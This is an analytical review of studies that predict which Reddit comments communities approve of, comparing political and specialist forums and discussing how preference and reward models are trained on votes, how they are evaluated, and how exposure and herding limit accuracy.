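# Predicting Approval in Politically Polarised and Specialist Online Communities, and What It Means for Preference Models

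## Votes, communities and the models that predict approval

Reddit is a discussion website divided into topic-based forums called subreddits, each with its own members, volunteer moderators and rules. Reddit (2024) counted more than 100,000 active subreddits in a draft prospectus for its share offering. Readers vote comments up or down, and researchers train models on those votes to predict which comments a subreddit's members will approve of.

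If someone asks on Reddit whether the country should admit more migrants, an answer calling for stricter border enforcement would probably get more approval than one calling for more legal routes in r/Conservative, a forum for American conservatives, and less in r/askliberal. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case to illustrate why one model of what "people" prefer can fail both forums. A model can predict some other differences in approval without knowing anything about users' politics. r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers, so on a question about the fall of a Bronze Age city, four paragraphs with cited sources should do better there than a confident single line. The short answer might do better in r/History, which takes similar questions but, as Kumar and colleagues point out, does not enforce that standard.

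Evidence is mixed on whether approval is harder to predict in political forums than in specialist ones, meaning forums about a field of knowledge or a practical subject. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled thirteen subreddits and singled out the political ones for low accuracy, which they attributed to fast-changing topics, diverse ideologies and the identity of participants. But Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, a benchmark of 75,000 comments from fifteen subreddits, found politics the most predictable of the five fields they covered. The immigration case can support either view, since anyone who knows which forum is voting can guess the result.

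### What a score records

Each user has one vote per comment, up or down, and can change it later. According to *What Is Reddit?*, an introductory guide to the site, an upvote means that the user likes the comment or at least thinks others should see it, and a downvote means the opposite. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Every comment starts with one upvote, and all voting is anonymous. By default, the comments with the highest scores appear at the top of the page. A comment with more downvotes than upvotes may be hidden, depending on the reader's settings (Pew Research Center, 2016).

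Reddit users can vote without giving a reason. MakeUseOf, a technology site, advises them not to downvote things just because they disagree, which suggests that many people do. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* (2019) notes that the meaning of a vote also varies between communities and between users. An upvote may mean "well sourced" in r/AskHistorians and "I agree" in r/Conservative. Researchers therefore treat the score as a measure of approval in a narrow sense, meaning how much the people who voted liked the comment, rather than of its quality or truth. In r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience, a correct answer may well score lower than a funny one.

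A score also leaves out how the votes were split. A comment with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has the same score as one with 208 and 200, although three in four voters upvoted the first and only about half upvoted the second. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014) compares three ways to summarise a post's votes: the number of upvotes, the upvotes as a share of all votes, and the difference between upvotes and downvotes. It uses the share, which corresponded well to how positively people perceive a given mix of votes. Most work on Reddit comments uses the difference, which Reddit publishes with some random noise added.

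### Two ways to train a model on votes

A preference model takes a text and returns a score meant to rank texts as a person or group would. We write f(a) for the score that a model f gives a comment a.

The regression models predict the logarithm of a comment's score. Park and colleagues trained a separate one for each subreddit, starting from DialogRPT, an older model already trained on a large body of Reddit data. Training reduced the squared difference between the predicted and actual log scores. The most accurate version used the comment, the title of the post it appeared under and the time of posting.

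The logarithm matters because Reddit scores vary so widely. Suppose a model predicts 100 for two comments whose actual scores are 10 and 1,000. On the raw scale, the squared errors are 8,100 and 810,000, so the popular comment would dominate training. In base-10 logarithms, the prediction is 2 and the true values are 1 and 3. Both errors are 1, so a tenfold miss counts equally at any score. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so the method needs a separate rule for comments with those scores.

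The pairwise method drops the size of the score and keeps only which comment won. Kumar and colleagues took pairs of comments from the same thread and counted one as preferred if it had more upvotes even though its author had posted it later. (An early comment has longer to collect votes, so a late winner is safer evidence.) They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests that dates from 1952:

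P(a preferred to b) = σ(f(a) − f(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero into 50%. If f(a) is 1.2 and f(b) is 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives comment a a 69% chance of winning. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the winner. If a won, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If b won, it is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. Training then raises the winner's number and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the loser. That probability is 0.31 if a won and 0.69 if b won, so the adjustment is more than twice as large when the less likely comment wins.

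The formula uses only the difference between the two numbers, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability at 69%. Because both comments in a pair answer the same post, training doesn't force answers to different posts onto one scale. A 1.2 under a question about tax and a 1.2 under a question about vaccines don't necessarily mean equal approval. A regression model's outputs can be compared across posts because they estimate the score itself, but the model has to account for everything that raises a score without making the comment better liked, such as a busy thread.

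With either method, researchers still have to choose whose votes to use. A pooled model is trained on votes from many communities, with no label showing which community each vote came from. A community-conditioned model is either trained on a single community, as Park and colleagues' models were, or given the community's name along with the text. Kumar and colleagues trained their reward models both with and without the subreddit's name at the front of the input. *The Language of Approval* (2025) likewise compares one model for 100 subreddits with 100 local ones. The choice matters a good deal for the two immigration answers, because a pooled model has no information about which forum is voting.

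### Pairwise accuracy and AUROC

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comment pairs in which the model ranks the better-scored comment higher. Random guessing would get 50%. Park and colleagues report accuracies from about 59% to about 81% across subreddits and versions of their model.

An accuracy of 70% is modest when there are only two choices. A model could reach it by ordering 40% of the pairs correctly and choosing at random for the other 60%, because half of the random choices would be right. If a model with 70% accuracy ranked ten comments, it would put about 13 or 14 of the 45 possible pairs in the wrong order.

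Whether 70% is also a poor result depends on the accuracy ceiling, which is the best accuracy any model could reach with the given inputs and labels. Suppose two comments finish with scores of 14 and 12. If a few other people had voted, the order might have flipped, and no model that reads only the text could have predicted that. When many pairs are this close, the ceiling is well below 100%. Low accuracy on a political forum could therefore mean either that the model missed a pattern in what members like or that there was little pattern left to find.

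Goyal and colleagues used another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They labelled a comment high if its score was in the top 5% for its subreddit and low if it was below the 70th percentile, and left out the rest. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn high comment above a randomly drawn low one, and guessing gives 0.5. It doesn't require a cut-off above which the model's output counts as "high". Suppose a model gives three high comments 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two low comments 0.7 and 0.3. It orders four of the six possible pairs of one high and one low comment correctly, so its AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

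Both measures count correctly ordered pairs, but they use different pairs, so an AUROC of 0.70 should not be read as an accuracy of 70%. Goyal and colleagues' labels exclude many of the close calls that a random draw would include. A model with an AUROC of 0.70 on the clearer cases that remain would probably get fewer than 70% of random pairs right.

### What the models are for

The most direct use of these predictions is ranking, where a site can move up a new comment that members would probably like before the votes have come in. A moderation aid shows the prediction to a moderator instead. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a tool that gives each post and comment one of five coloured labels, from "Highly undesirable" for the bottom fifth of predicted reception to "Highly desirable" for the top fifth, and cautions that the prediction is a noisy signal, not ground truth about quality.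 A preference model can also serve as a reward model, which helps to train a language model. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Goyal and colleagues propose this use for models of community approval. Kumar and colleagues pursued the same goal with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Both methods move the language model towards whatever the voters rewarded. An earlier collection, the Stanford Human Preference dataset, drew its Reddit votes largely from knowledge-seeking forums and was used to improve language models in general, so the tastes of specialist communities have already influenced models meant for everyone.

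### Two senses of "polarised"

People call a political forum polarised when opposed camps meet in it or when it belongs to one camp in a divided society. The two kinds of forum provide very different training data for a model.

In communities where opposing political camps mix, the same comment can do well or badly depending on who votes. Suppose 100 people vote on a comment in favour of stricter immigration rules, with supporters of such rules upvoting it and everyone else downvoting it. If 60 are supporters, the comment scores 60 − 40, or +20. If only 45 of the next evening's 100 voters are supporters, it scores −10. A model that reads only the text must make the same prediction for both evenings, so it will be wrong about at least one.

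Scores are easier to predict in a forum where most voters share a political side. A comment with 90 supporters among 100 voters scores +80, and one with 85 still scores +70. A comment's political stance is visible in its wording, so a model trained on the forum's votes can learn which stance voters favour. But if nearly every comment takes that side, stance doesn't distinguish them, and the model has to rank them by wit, timing or tone, as it would in a cooking forum.

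Park and colleagues' explanation, which relies on diverse ideologies, best fits a forum with mixed politics. But the three political subreddits they modelled, r/libertarian, r/democrats and r/republican, are each named after a party or a creed. Neither the names nor the scores establish who votes there, since opponents can visit, a creed can have factions, and Reddit does not release individual votes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they had to treat each community as if its members all had the same preferences.

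Goyal and colleagues' political group includes both kinds of forum. r/PoliticalDiscussion and r/CanadaPolitics are open to general debate, while r/socialism favours one side. If approval is hard to predict in the first two and easy in the third, the claim about political communities holds for only one sense of "polarised", and an average over the group would hide this.

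## Measured accuracy in political and specialist communities

The claim that political forums are hard to predict comes from one paragraph in an appendix by Park and colleagues. They were studying social norms, such as how casual or sarcastic a comment can be before a community stops liking it, and needed a model that predicts approval as part of their method. They reported the model's accuracy for each subreddit to check how well it worked. Three later papers also report accuracy by forum or topic. In two of them, accuracy is lower for politics than for the specialist forums, by very different margins, and in the third it is higher.

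### The original result

Park and colleagues picked the most active subreddits on four topics: three on politics, three on science, three on gender and four on finance. They used comments from 2019 to 2023 that replied directly to a post, excluding edited and deleted comments and any made more than a day after the post. For each subreddit they trained four versions of the model. The first used only the comment, and the others successively added the post's title, the time of posting and the author. To test each version, they drew random pairs of comments from the subreddit and counted how often the model ranked them in the same order as their real scores.

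The table gives the pairwise accuracy, in per cent, for the political and science forums. The means are simple averages of the forum figures.

| Forum | Comment | + title | + time | + author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/republican | 62.7 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
| r/democrats | 60.0 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| r/libertarian | 58.9 | 61.4 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| **Politics, mean** | 60.5 | 63.6 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
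| r/asksciencediscussion | 60.8 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| r/shittyaskscience | 59.8 | 66.3 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| r/askscience | 62.9 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| **Science, mean** | 61.2 | 65.0 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| **Finance, mean of four** | 63.9 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| **Gender, mean of three** | 60.0 | 67.7 | 78.8 | 78.5 |

In the most accurate version overall, which left out the author, mean accuracy was 1.5 points lower for the political forums than for the science forums. Most of the gap comes from r/libertarian, which had the lowest accuracy of all thirteen forums. Without it, the political mean would be 73.3, above the science mean. r/democrats scored higher than every science forum, and r/republican scored slightly higher than r/stocks and r/wallstreetbets, which both scored 70.3. The parody forum r/shittyaskscience scored highest of the three science forums, and without it the science mean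 would drop to just under 72.

With so few forums, the order of the two topics could easily be due to which forums Park and colleagues happened to choose. If the forums are treated as random draws from their topics, the difference between the two means has a standard error (the typical size of the error from chance alone) of about 2.6 points. The gap of 1.5 points is well within that. When the model saw only the comment, the gap was 0.6 points.

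The version with author data is better evidence for the claim. With that data, the model was less accurate on all three political forums than on any of the three science forums, and the gap between the means grew to 2.4 points. Most of the change came from r/democrats, where adding author data lowered accuracy by more than five points. Extra information shouldn't make comments harder to rank, so the model may have overfitted to particular authors, or the earlier 75.7 for r/democrats may have come from a lucky training run. If the run was lucky, the true gap is probably closer to two points than to one.

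The appendix paragraph contrasts the political forums with r/askwomen, which had the highest accuracy of all at 80.8%. Accuracy was much lower on the political forums than on the gender forums, by 7.5 points. But science was also 6 points below the gender forums and finance nearly 6, so the gender forums are the exception in these data. When the model saw only the comment, the gender forums had the lowest mean accuracy of the four topics.

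This makes it harder to accept the three causes that Park and colleagues proposed: fast-changing topics, diverse ideologies and the identity of participants. They offered these as an interpretation and ran no experiment to separate them. Each cause would have to explain why politics is harder than gender without also implying that r/stocks, where ideology is hardly the main subject, should be easy. The party forums r/democrats and r/republican raise a similar difficulty, because they followed the same American politics over the same years, yet their accuracies in the best version differ by almost five points, more than three times the gap between politics and science.

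### A larger sample of forums

Kumar and colleagues covered 187 subreddits, including 63 on politics and 71 on science, so a single unusual forum affects their averages much less. They tested whether information about which community is voting improves a model, and also measured the model's accuracy in each of five topic groups.

Their comment pairs came from a Reddit archive collected in April 2023. They kept only posts that asked a question, and dropped those with links, images or adult content. The winning comment had to be posted later than the losing one and have at least twice as many upvotes. They discarded pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, and took no more than five pairs from any thread. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta, and tested them on threads they had held back.

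Without the subreddit's name, the models ordered 66.1% of science pairs correctly, 65.7% of finance pairs, 64.1% of history pairs, 63.4% of political pairs and 63.3% of gender pairs. Accuracy was 2.7 points lower on political pairs than on science pairs. The test had 6,431 political pairs and 4,263 science pairs, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because pairs from the same thread resemble each other, but sampling chance probably doesn't explain the gap. When the models also had the subreddit's name, the gap narrowed to 2.0 points.

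This is the best evidence that approval is harder to predict in political forums, but the effect is small. The model would get fewer than three more pairs right per 100 in science than in politics. The history result is based on 714 pairs from five forums, including r/AskHistorians, and has a standard error of 1.8 points, so accuracy in history could be close to that in either science or politics.

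The topic names also cover a wide range of forums, and r/geopolitics appears in both the science and political groups. r/flying, a forum for pilots, was the largest source of science test pairs, with 14%. r/askscience supplied 7%, and the group also includes forums for dentists, machinists, gardeners and snake owners. It is a fair sample of specialist communities in the broad sense, though much of it isn't science. The political group combines forums for open debate, such as r/PoliticalDiscussion, with forums for supporters of one candidate, such as r/SandersForPresident. Its average therefore can't show whether the lower accuracy comes from forums where opposing camps meet or from forums for one side.

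The appendix also contains tables of scores for individual subreddits, but these measure how well a classifier could guess which subreddit a post came from, so they don't supply the missing breakdown. In them, r/personalfinance scores 84 and r/Conservative 31. The low score for r/Conservative means that its questions look like those in other political forums, not that its members' votes are hard to predict.

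The gender forums were the easiest group to predict for Park and colleagues but the hardest for Kumar and colleagues. Both studies included r/askmen, r/askwomen and r/asktransgender, which supplied 29% of Kumar and colleagues' gender test pairs. The most likely reason for the reversal is that Kumar and colleagues compared comments within one thread and gave the model no posting times, so it had to rely on the text. When Park and colleagues' models had only the comment, gender was also the hardest group, followed by politics. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on which topics are hard to predict from wording alone, and in both, politics is slightly harder than science.

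### One political forum among forty-five

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap in *PrefPalette*. They gathered comments, nearly all from 2022, from 680 active subreddits and randomly selected 45 of those subreddits for testing. Their model averaged 84.9% accuracy across the 45. It reached 91.6% on r/AskHistorians and 75.4% on r/Conservative, a difference of more than 16 points.

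The model is a small version of Llama, trained with the help of predictors for nineteen attributes of a comment. Nine attributes concern style, such as formality, humour and sarcasm. The other ten are human values from a standard psychological list, such as tradition, achievement and security. For formality, Li and colleagues had a much larger Llama model rewrite a comment at five levels of formality while keeping its meaning, then trained a small predictor to pick the more formal of two versions. They repeated this for every attribute. The preference model combines its own representation of the comment with the predictors' output, and learns which attributes matter in which setting. During training, Li and colleagues hid the attribute information more and more often so that the finished model could work without it.

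The gap between the two forums doesn't come from the attributes, because a version of the model without them scored 90.5% on r/AskHistorians and 74.5% on r/Conservative. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no training on r/AskHistorians votes, to choose the better-liked comment. It was right 66.8% of the time on that forum, against an average of 57.9% over all 45 forums. A general reader must therefore be able to see some of what r/AskHistorians rewards.

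Li and colleagues attribute the high accuracies to well-established community norms. In r/AskHistorians, verbosity had the most weight in their model, which fits a forum whose members expect long answers. But length can be only a small part of the explanation, because its correlation with a comment's score there was just 0.12.

r/AskHistorians was not alone at the top. r/confession, where people admit to things they have done, reached 91.8%, and r/humor reached 91.4%. r/AskOuija, a game in which commenters spell out answers one letter at a time, reached 90.6%. None of these is a specialist community. A forum can evidently be very predictable without any body of expert knowledge, perhaps because its members agree on what they came for.

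Accuracy on other forums about a subject or a trade was much closer to that on r/Conservative. It was 80.2% on r/explainlikeimfive, which asks for simple explanations, and 78.2% on r/KitchenConfidential, which is for restaurant workers. Several non-political forums had lower accuracy than r/Conservative. Accuracy was 72.9% on r/destiny2, which is about a video game, 72.0% on r/TooAfraidToAsk, 70.2% on r/unpopularopinion and 69.4% on r/NoStupidQuestions.

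Li and colleagues give individual results for only twelve of the 45 forums, and r/Conservative is the only political forum among the twelve. Accuracy averages about 80% across these twelve, so it must average nearly 87% across the other 33. Accuracy on r/Conservative is thus well below that of a typical forum in the sample, but one forum can't establish a pattern for politics. It also serves one political camp, so it is weak evidence about forums where opposing camps vote on the same comments.

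### The opposite order

Goyal and colleagues found politics the easiest topic to predict. Their benchmark has fifteen subreddits in five groups of three:

- **Politics:** r/CanadaPolitics, r/PoliticalDiscussion and r/socialism
- **Science:** r/science, r/askscience and r/Futurology
- **Questions and answers:** r/AskWomen, r/AskHistorians and r/IAmA, where people with unusual jobs or experiences take questions
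- **Advice:** r/personalfinance, r/legaladvice and r/DIY
- **Gaming:** r/Games, r/2007scape and r/DestinyTheGame

Goyal and colleagues used comments from May 2016 to February 2017. After removing deleted comments, those by probable bots and those of five words or fewer, they took 2,500 high-scoring and 2,500 low-scoring comments from each subreddit. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

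Goyal and colleagues tested nine models. Logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used measured features of the text such as readability and sentiment. For each forum, they trained separate copies of BERT and ModernBERT, two language models built for classifying text. They also trained two small chat models, Gemma and Qwen, and prompted three OpenAI models without training them. The table shows the AUROC for five of the nine.

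| Topic | Logistic regression | BERT | ModernBERT | Gemma, trained | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Questions and answers | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Advice | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Gaming | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Eight of the nine models were most accurate on politics. For the ninth, GPT-5-mini, politics tied with two other topics at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Accuracy was 0.03 to 0.07 higher on politics than on science. Science had the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy for most models, but Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4o-mini were less accurate on gaming.

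All nine models were most accurate on the political forums, but they judged comments from the same fifteen forums, so if the three political ones happen to be unusually easy, every model will benefit. The number of comments is large enough: with about 1,000 test comments per forum, ModernBERT's 0.04 gap between politics and science is roughly three standard errors. The small number of forums leaves more uncertainty. ModernBERT's results varied by about 0.04 from one forum to another, so the difference between two averages of three forums has a standard error of about 0.03. Goyal and colleagues showed fairly convincingly that these three political forums were more predictable than these three science forums, but it is much less certain that political forums in general are more predictable.

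Goyal and colleagues report results only by topic, so r/socialism alone could explain the lead. If ModernBERT scored 0.84 there and 0.72 on each of the two debate forums, the political average would still be 0.76, and the debate forums would be no easier to predict than science.

The comparison with specialist communities also depends on which group represents them. The advice group includes r/personalfinance, r/legaladvice and r/DIY, which are specialist forums in a practical sense, and it was only 0.02 behind politics with ModernBERT. The questions group, which includes r/AskHistorians, the most obviously specialist forum of the fifteen, was 0.01 behind.

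Goyal and colleagues tentatively suggest that well-liked political comments share more consistent language, such as civility and well-reasoned argument, while different sciences value different things. Another of their analyses offers little support for the political half of this explanation. They measured how much each kind of feature pushed the XGBoost model towards a "high" prediction. In politics, readable writing pushed it upwards, while polite, agreeable and supportive language pushed it slightly downwards, as did words that express reasoning, causes and certainty. The explanation could still be right, because word counts are a crude way to detect a good argument. But the votes may equally have depended on something else in the text, such as which side a comment took.

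An older study, *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (Horne, Adalı and Sikdar, 2017), also found high accuracy in a political forum. It used comments from 2013, and its model used timing and sentiment to predict which reply would finish top of its thread. The model picked the right comment in 72% of threads in r/worldpolitics, 67% in r/AskHistorians, 50% in r/science and 41% in r/askscience. The lowest figure of the eleven forums was 25%, for r/AskReddit, which takes questions on any subject. Horne and colleagues attributed this to its range of topics and very general audience. That would also fit the low accuracy of r/NoStupidQuestions and r/TooAfraidToAsk eight years later, though r/confession also covers a broad range of subjects and was among the easiest to predict.

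The 2013 figures may be unreliable because a baseline that used only timing never found the top comment in any forum. Guessing would have done far better, so the test itself may be faulty. The study is useful mainly as a sign that the disagreement about political forums predates current models.

### The four studies side by side

The next table compares politics with the nearest specialist group in each of the four recent studies. The last column divides the model's margin over guessing in the political forums by its margin in the specialist ones. For example, Park and colleagues' model scores 21.3 points above 50% in politics and 22.8 points above in science, which gives 94%. A figure below 100% means that politics was harder to predict. The table leaves out *The Language of Approval* because that paper predicts the reception of posts, which start threads, and the table compares results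 for comments.

| Study | Votes from | Political forums | Specialist forums | Measure | Political | Specialist | Ratio of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 2019–2023 | 3 | 3 on science | Accuracy, random pairs | 71.3% | 72.8% | 94% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Archive of 2023 | 63 | 71 on science | Accuracy, pairs within a thread | 63.4% | 66.1% | 83% |
| Li and colleagues | 2022 | r/Conservative | r/AskHistorians | Accuracy, pairs | 75.4% | 91.6% | 61% |
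| Goyal and colleagues | 2016–2017 | 3 | 3 on science | AUROC, high against low scores | 0.76 | 0.72 | 118% |

The 61% for Li and colleagues is a ratio between two single forums, and one of them, r/AskHistorians, is close to the top of their sample. Replacing it with r/KitchenConfidential would raise the ratio to 90%. The other three rows compare groups, and none of the differences is large.

Three studies fall on one side and one on the other, but the three aren't independent. Chan Young Park co-wrote all three, and Li and colleagues built on the earlier method and data preparation of Park and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues have by far the widest sample of political forums, so their result should probably count most. It supports slightly lower accuracy on political forums, on average, when a model has to choose between two answers to the same question.

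The choice of forums may explain some of the conflict with Goyal and colleagues, although all three of their political forums also appear in the larger sample, where they supply 18% of the political test pairs. The two studies could both be right about their own forums if those three are easier to predict than the other sixty.

Accuracy often differs more within a topic than between topics. It varied by up to 8.4 points among the three political forums that Park and colleagues studied, while the political and science means differed by 1.5 points. The political average is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will work in a particular political forum, and it would be better to test the model on that forum's own votes.

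Even then, the figure would depend heavily on the test. Park and colleagues' method averaged 73.9% on their own thirteen forums and 83.7% when Li and colleagues applied it to their 45. The basic approach was the same, but the forums, data and base model changed. The difference of almost ten points is larger than the gap between any two topics in either of the studies that report accuracy by topic.

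## How votes are collected and how tests are built

A model's accuracy depends partly on how a forum collects votes and which comments researchers choose to compare. Either could lead to low accuracy on a political forum, even if its members' tastes were no harder to learn than anyone else's.

### Who sees a comment

People can vote only on comments they see. Reddit's readers have to open a post to see any comments, and by default the site displays only the top 200, although a popular post can attract thousands. Reddit also ranks each comment against the other replies to the same post or comment, so few people see a good reply to a badly ranked comment. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) found that most comments never receive any votes. A comment that stays at its starting score of 1 may have had no readers, or many who were indifferent to it.

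Early votes on a comment matter because they influence who sees it next. In MusicLab, an online experiment from 2006, visitors could listen to and download unknown songs. Eight groups of visitors saw the songs ranked by their own group's downloads, and a ninth saw them in random order. Some songs that led the list in one group did badly in another, and only the best and worst songs had fairly consistent results.

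Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, estimated how much exposure distorts scores on Reddit and on Hacker News, a similar site for programmers. Stoddard defined an article's quality as the score it would have had if the site had ranked articles at random and hidden their scores. To estimate it, Stoddard recorded the votes and position of each ranked article every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, and fitted this model:

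expected votes in ten minutes = exp(q + p + b × age + c × log S)

Here q is the article's quality (on a log scale), p is the effect of its position on the page, and S is its current score. Articles move up and down the page, so comparing the same article's votes at different positions shows how much position contributed. When Stoddard fitted the model to the eight ranked MusicLab groups, it explained 80% of the variation in downloads in the random-order group.

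The rank correlation between estimated quality and final score was 0.80 on Hacker News, 0.75 in r/todayilearned, 0.63 in both r/videos and r/pics, 0.59 in r/news and 0.54 in r/worldnews. If quality and score are normally distributed, the better of two articles has the higher score about 80% of the time at a correlation of 0.80, and about 69% of the time at 0.54. Even a model given each article's exact quality would therefore get nearly a third of the pairs in r/worldnews wrong, unless it also had information about exposure.

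Of the six forums, the two news forums are closest to politics and Hacker News is closest to a specialist community, so these figures fit the claim that political forums are harder. But r/pics and r/videos were only slightly above the news forums, and Hacker News differs from Reddit in other ways, such as having no downvotes for articles. Stoddard also had to leave out articles that disappeared quickly. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News in the period, only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

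### Two experiments with random votes

Readers can also see how others have voted and may copy them. This is called herding, and it is hard to measure from ordinary data. Taylor (2013) points out in a *Science* paper on social influence bias that a comment with many upvotes may attract more simply because it is good.

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, *Science*, 2013) solved this problem by assigning votes at random. The five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a Reddit-like news site that the researchers could not name for legal reasons. They gave some comments a single upvote and others a single downvote, and kept the rest as controls.

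MIT News reported that the next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it (for example, 6.6% of viewers instead of 5%). These comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. An artificial downvote led some people to downvote the comment and others to upvote it in correction, and the two effects cancelled out. Taylor adds that the artificial votes didn't seem to attract a different kind of voter. The same groups of users upvoted a larger share of the comments they rated, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

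Upvotes attracted more upvotes on comments about politics, culture and society, and business, but no such herding was detected for economics, IT, "fun" or general news. This is direct evidence that political votes may be less independent of each other than votes on some specialist subjects. The topics don't divide neatly, though, since business showed herding and economics didn't. Some of the topics without detectable herding may also have had too few comments to reveal a modest effect.

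Herding could make political approval either harder or easier to predict. If the first few votes are random, herding makes the final score depend partly on chance, which no model can predict from the text. But if the first voters mostly upvote comments from their own side, herding widens the score gap between the two sides' comments, and a model can learn to predict that gap from the wording. The experiment didn't test which of these happens more often.

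Glenski and Weninger repeated the idea on Reddit and got nearly the opposite result for comments. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest comment on a fast-rising post every two minutes. It gave the comment an upvote, a downvote or nothing after a random delay of up to an hour, and recorded the score four days later. Across 96,486 comments, a downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average, and an upvote made no significant difference to the average. In a parallel experiment on 93,019 posts, an upvote raised the score by 11.02% and a downvote lowered it by 5.15%.

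The most likely reason for the difference is how the two sites order comments. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used listed comments by time, so an extra vote changed only the number that readers saw. On Reddit, a vote also moves the comment, and in a long thread one downvote may be enough to push it out of the visible 200. The averages are unreliable, though, because a few comments had enormous scores. When Glenski and Weninger compared the whole distributions, they did find that upvotes affected comments' scores. The effect shrank the longer the upvote was delayed, and an upvote cast an hour after the comment appeared made no significant difference.

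On Reddit, a single early downvote can have a lasting negative effect on a comment's score. A comment in a forum with two political camps is probably more likely to get one than an answer about soil chemistry, so its score would depend more on luck. But Glenski and Weninger didn't test this. They left the forum r/politic out of their comparison of posts because a bot submitted everything in it. The evidence for stronger herding in politics therefore comes from the 2013 site, which didn't rank comments by score.

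### Outside voters and removed comments

Votes can also come from outside the forum through vote brigading, in which a group of non-members arrives and votes the same way. Suppose 50 members vote on a comment and 40 of them like it, giving it a score of +30. If 50 outsiders then downvote it, its score falls to −20, although four in five of the members who voted approved. Park and colleagues mention that political subreddits have explicit rules against brigading and "disproportionate upvoting", which suggests that their moderators have had trouble with both. Without access to individual votes, researchers can't count the outsiders or filter them out.

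Moderators also change the data by removing comments that break a forum's rules. Park et al., Kumar et al. and Goyal et al. all dropped deleted comments, and Goyal et al. also dropped everything by banned authors. Dropping these comments removes some easy comparisons. For example, r/askscience doesn't allow jokes or memes, so if a moderator deletes a joke, the model never has to rank it below a serious answer. The remaining comments are more alike, which should make them harder to rank.

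Strict moderation could therefore make a specialist forum look less predictable than its members' tastes are. The effect can't be overwhelming, because r/AskHistorians enforces demanding standards and was still one of the most predictable forums that Li and colleagues tested. Moderators of political forums also remove comments for trolling, spam and other reasons, and without counts of the removals we can't know which kind of forum loses more of its easy cases.

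### The ceiling set by few votes

Even if every member saw every comment and voted independently, chance would put some pairs in the wrong order. Suppose 60% of members would upvote comment a and 55% would upvote comment b, and that everyone else would downvote them. Each comment gets n votes from randomly drawn members. On average, a then receives 0.05n more upvotes than b. The variance of that difference is n × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45), or 0.4875n, so its standard deviation is about 0.70√n. Dividing the average lead by its standard deviation gives

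z = 0.05n / √(0.4875n) ≈ 0.072√n

The chance that a finishes ahead is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

| Votes on each comment | z | Chance that a finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.32 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.72 | 76% |
| 500 | 1.60 | 95% |

These figures ignore ties, which would occur in about one in eight pairs with 20 votes per comment. They are accuracy ceilings for pairs like this one. A model that predicted the true rates exactly would always pick comment a, but it would still be marked wrong on 37% of pairs when judged by scores from 20 votes per comment.

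The calculation extends to a whole forum. Suppose the true upvote rates of its comments are spread around 60% with a standard deviation of ten points. The correlation between a comment's true rate and the share of upvotes it actually gets is

r = √(0.01 / (0.01 + 0.24/n))

and a model that knew the true rates would order a share of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of random pairs correctly. That gives a ceiling of about 74% with 20 votes per comment and 93% with 500.

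Real models are much less accurate. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the true rates will get about 63% of pairs right in the forum with 20 votes per comment and 70% in the forum with 500. The model is equally good in both forums and members' tastes are equally easy to learn, so the gap of nearly seven points comes entirely from the number of votes. That gap is more than twice the 2.7-point difference between politics and science in Kumar and colleagues' results.

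Raw accuracies from forums with different vote counts therefore can't be compared directly, yet both Park and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues report them. Adjusting them would be difficult because Reddit removed upvote and downvote totals from its site in 2014, so researchers can no longer tell how many people voted on a comment. Herding also makes the true ceilings lower than these calculations suggest, because 500 votes from people who partly copy each other contain less information than 500 independent votes.

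### How each test chooses its comments

Park and colleagues drew random pairs of comments from a forum, so the two usually came from different posts. Which comment scored higher therefore depended heavily on how many people read each thread. If 60% of voters like each of two comments, the one with 20 voters will score +4 and the one with 500 will score +100. A model can gain accuracy by guessing which thread was busier. The post's title and time of posting help with that guess, which is probably part of why adding them raised average accuracy from about 62% to 74%. The 74% therefore reflects how well the model predicts attention as well as approval.

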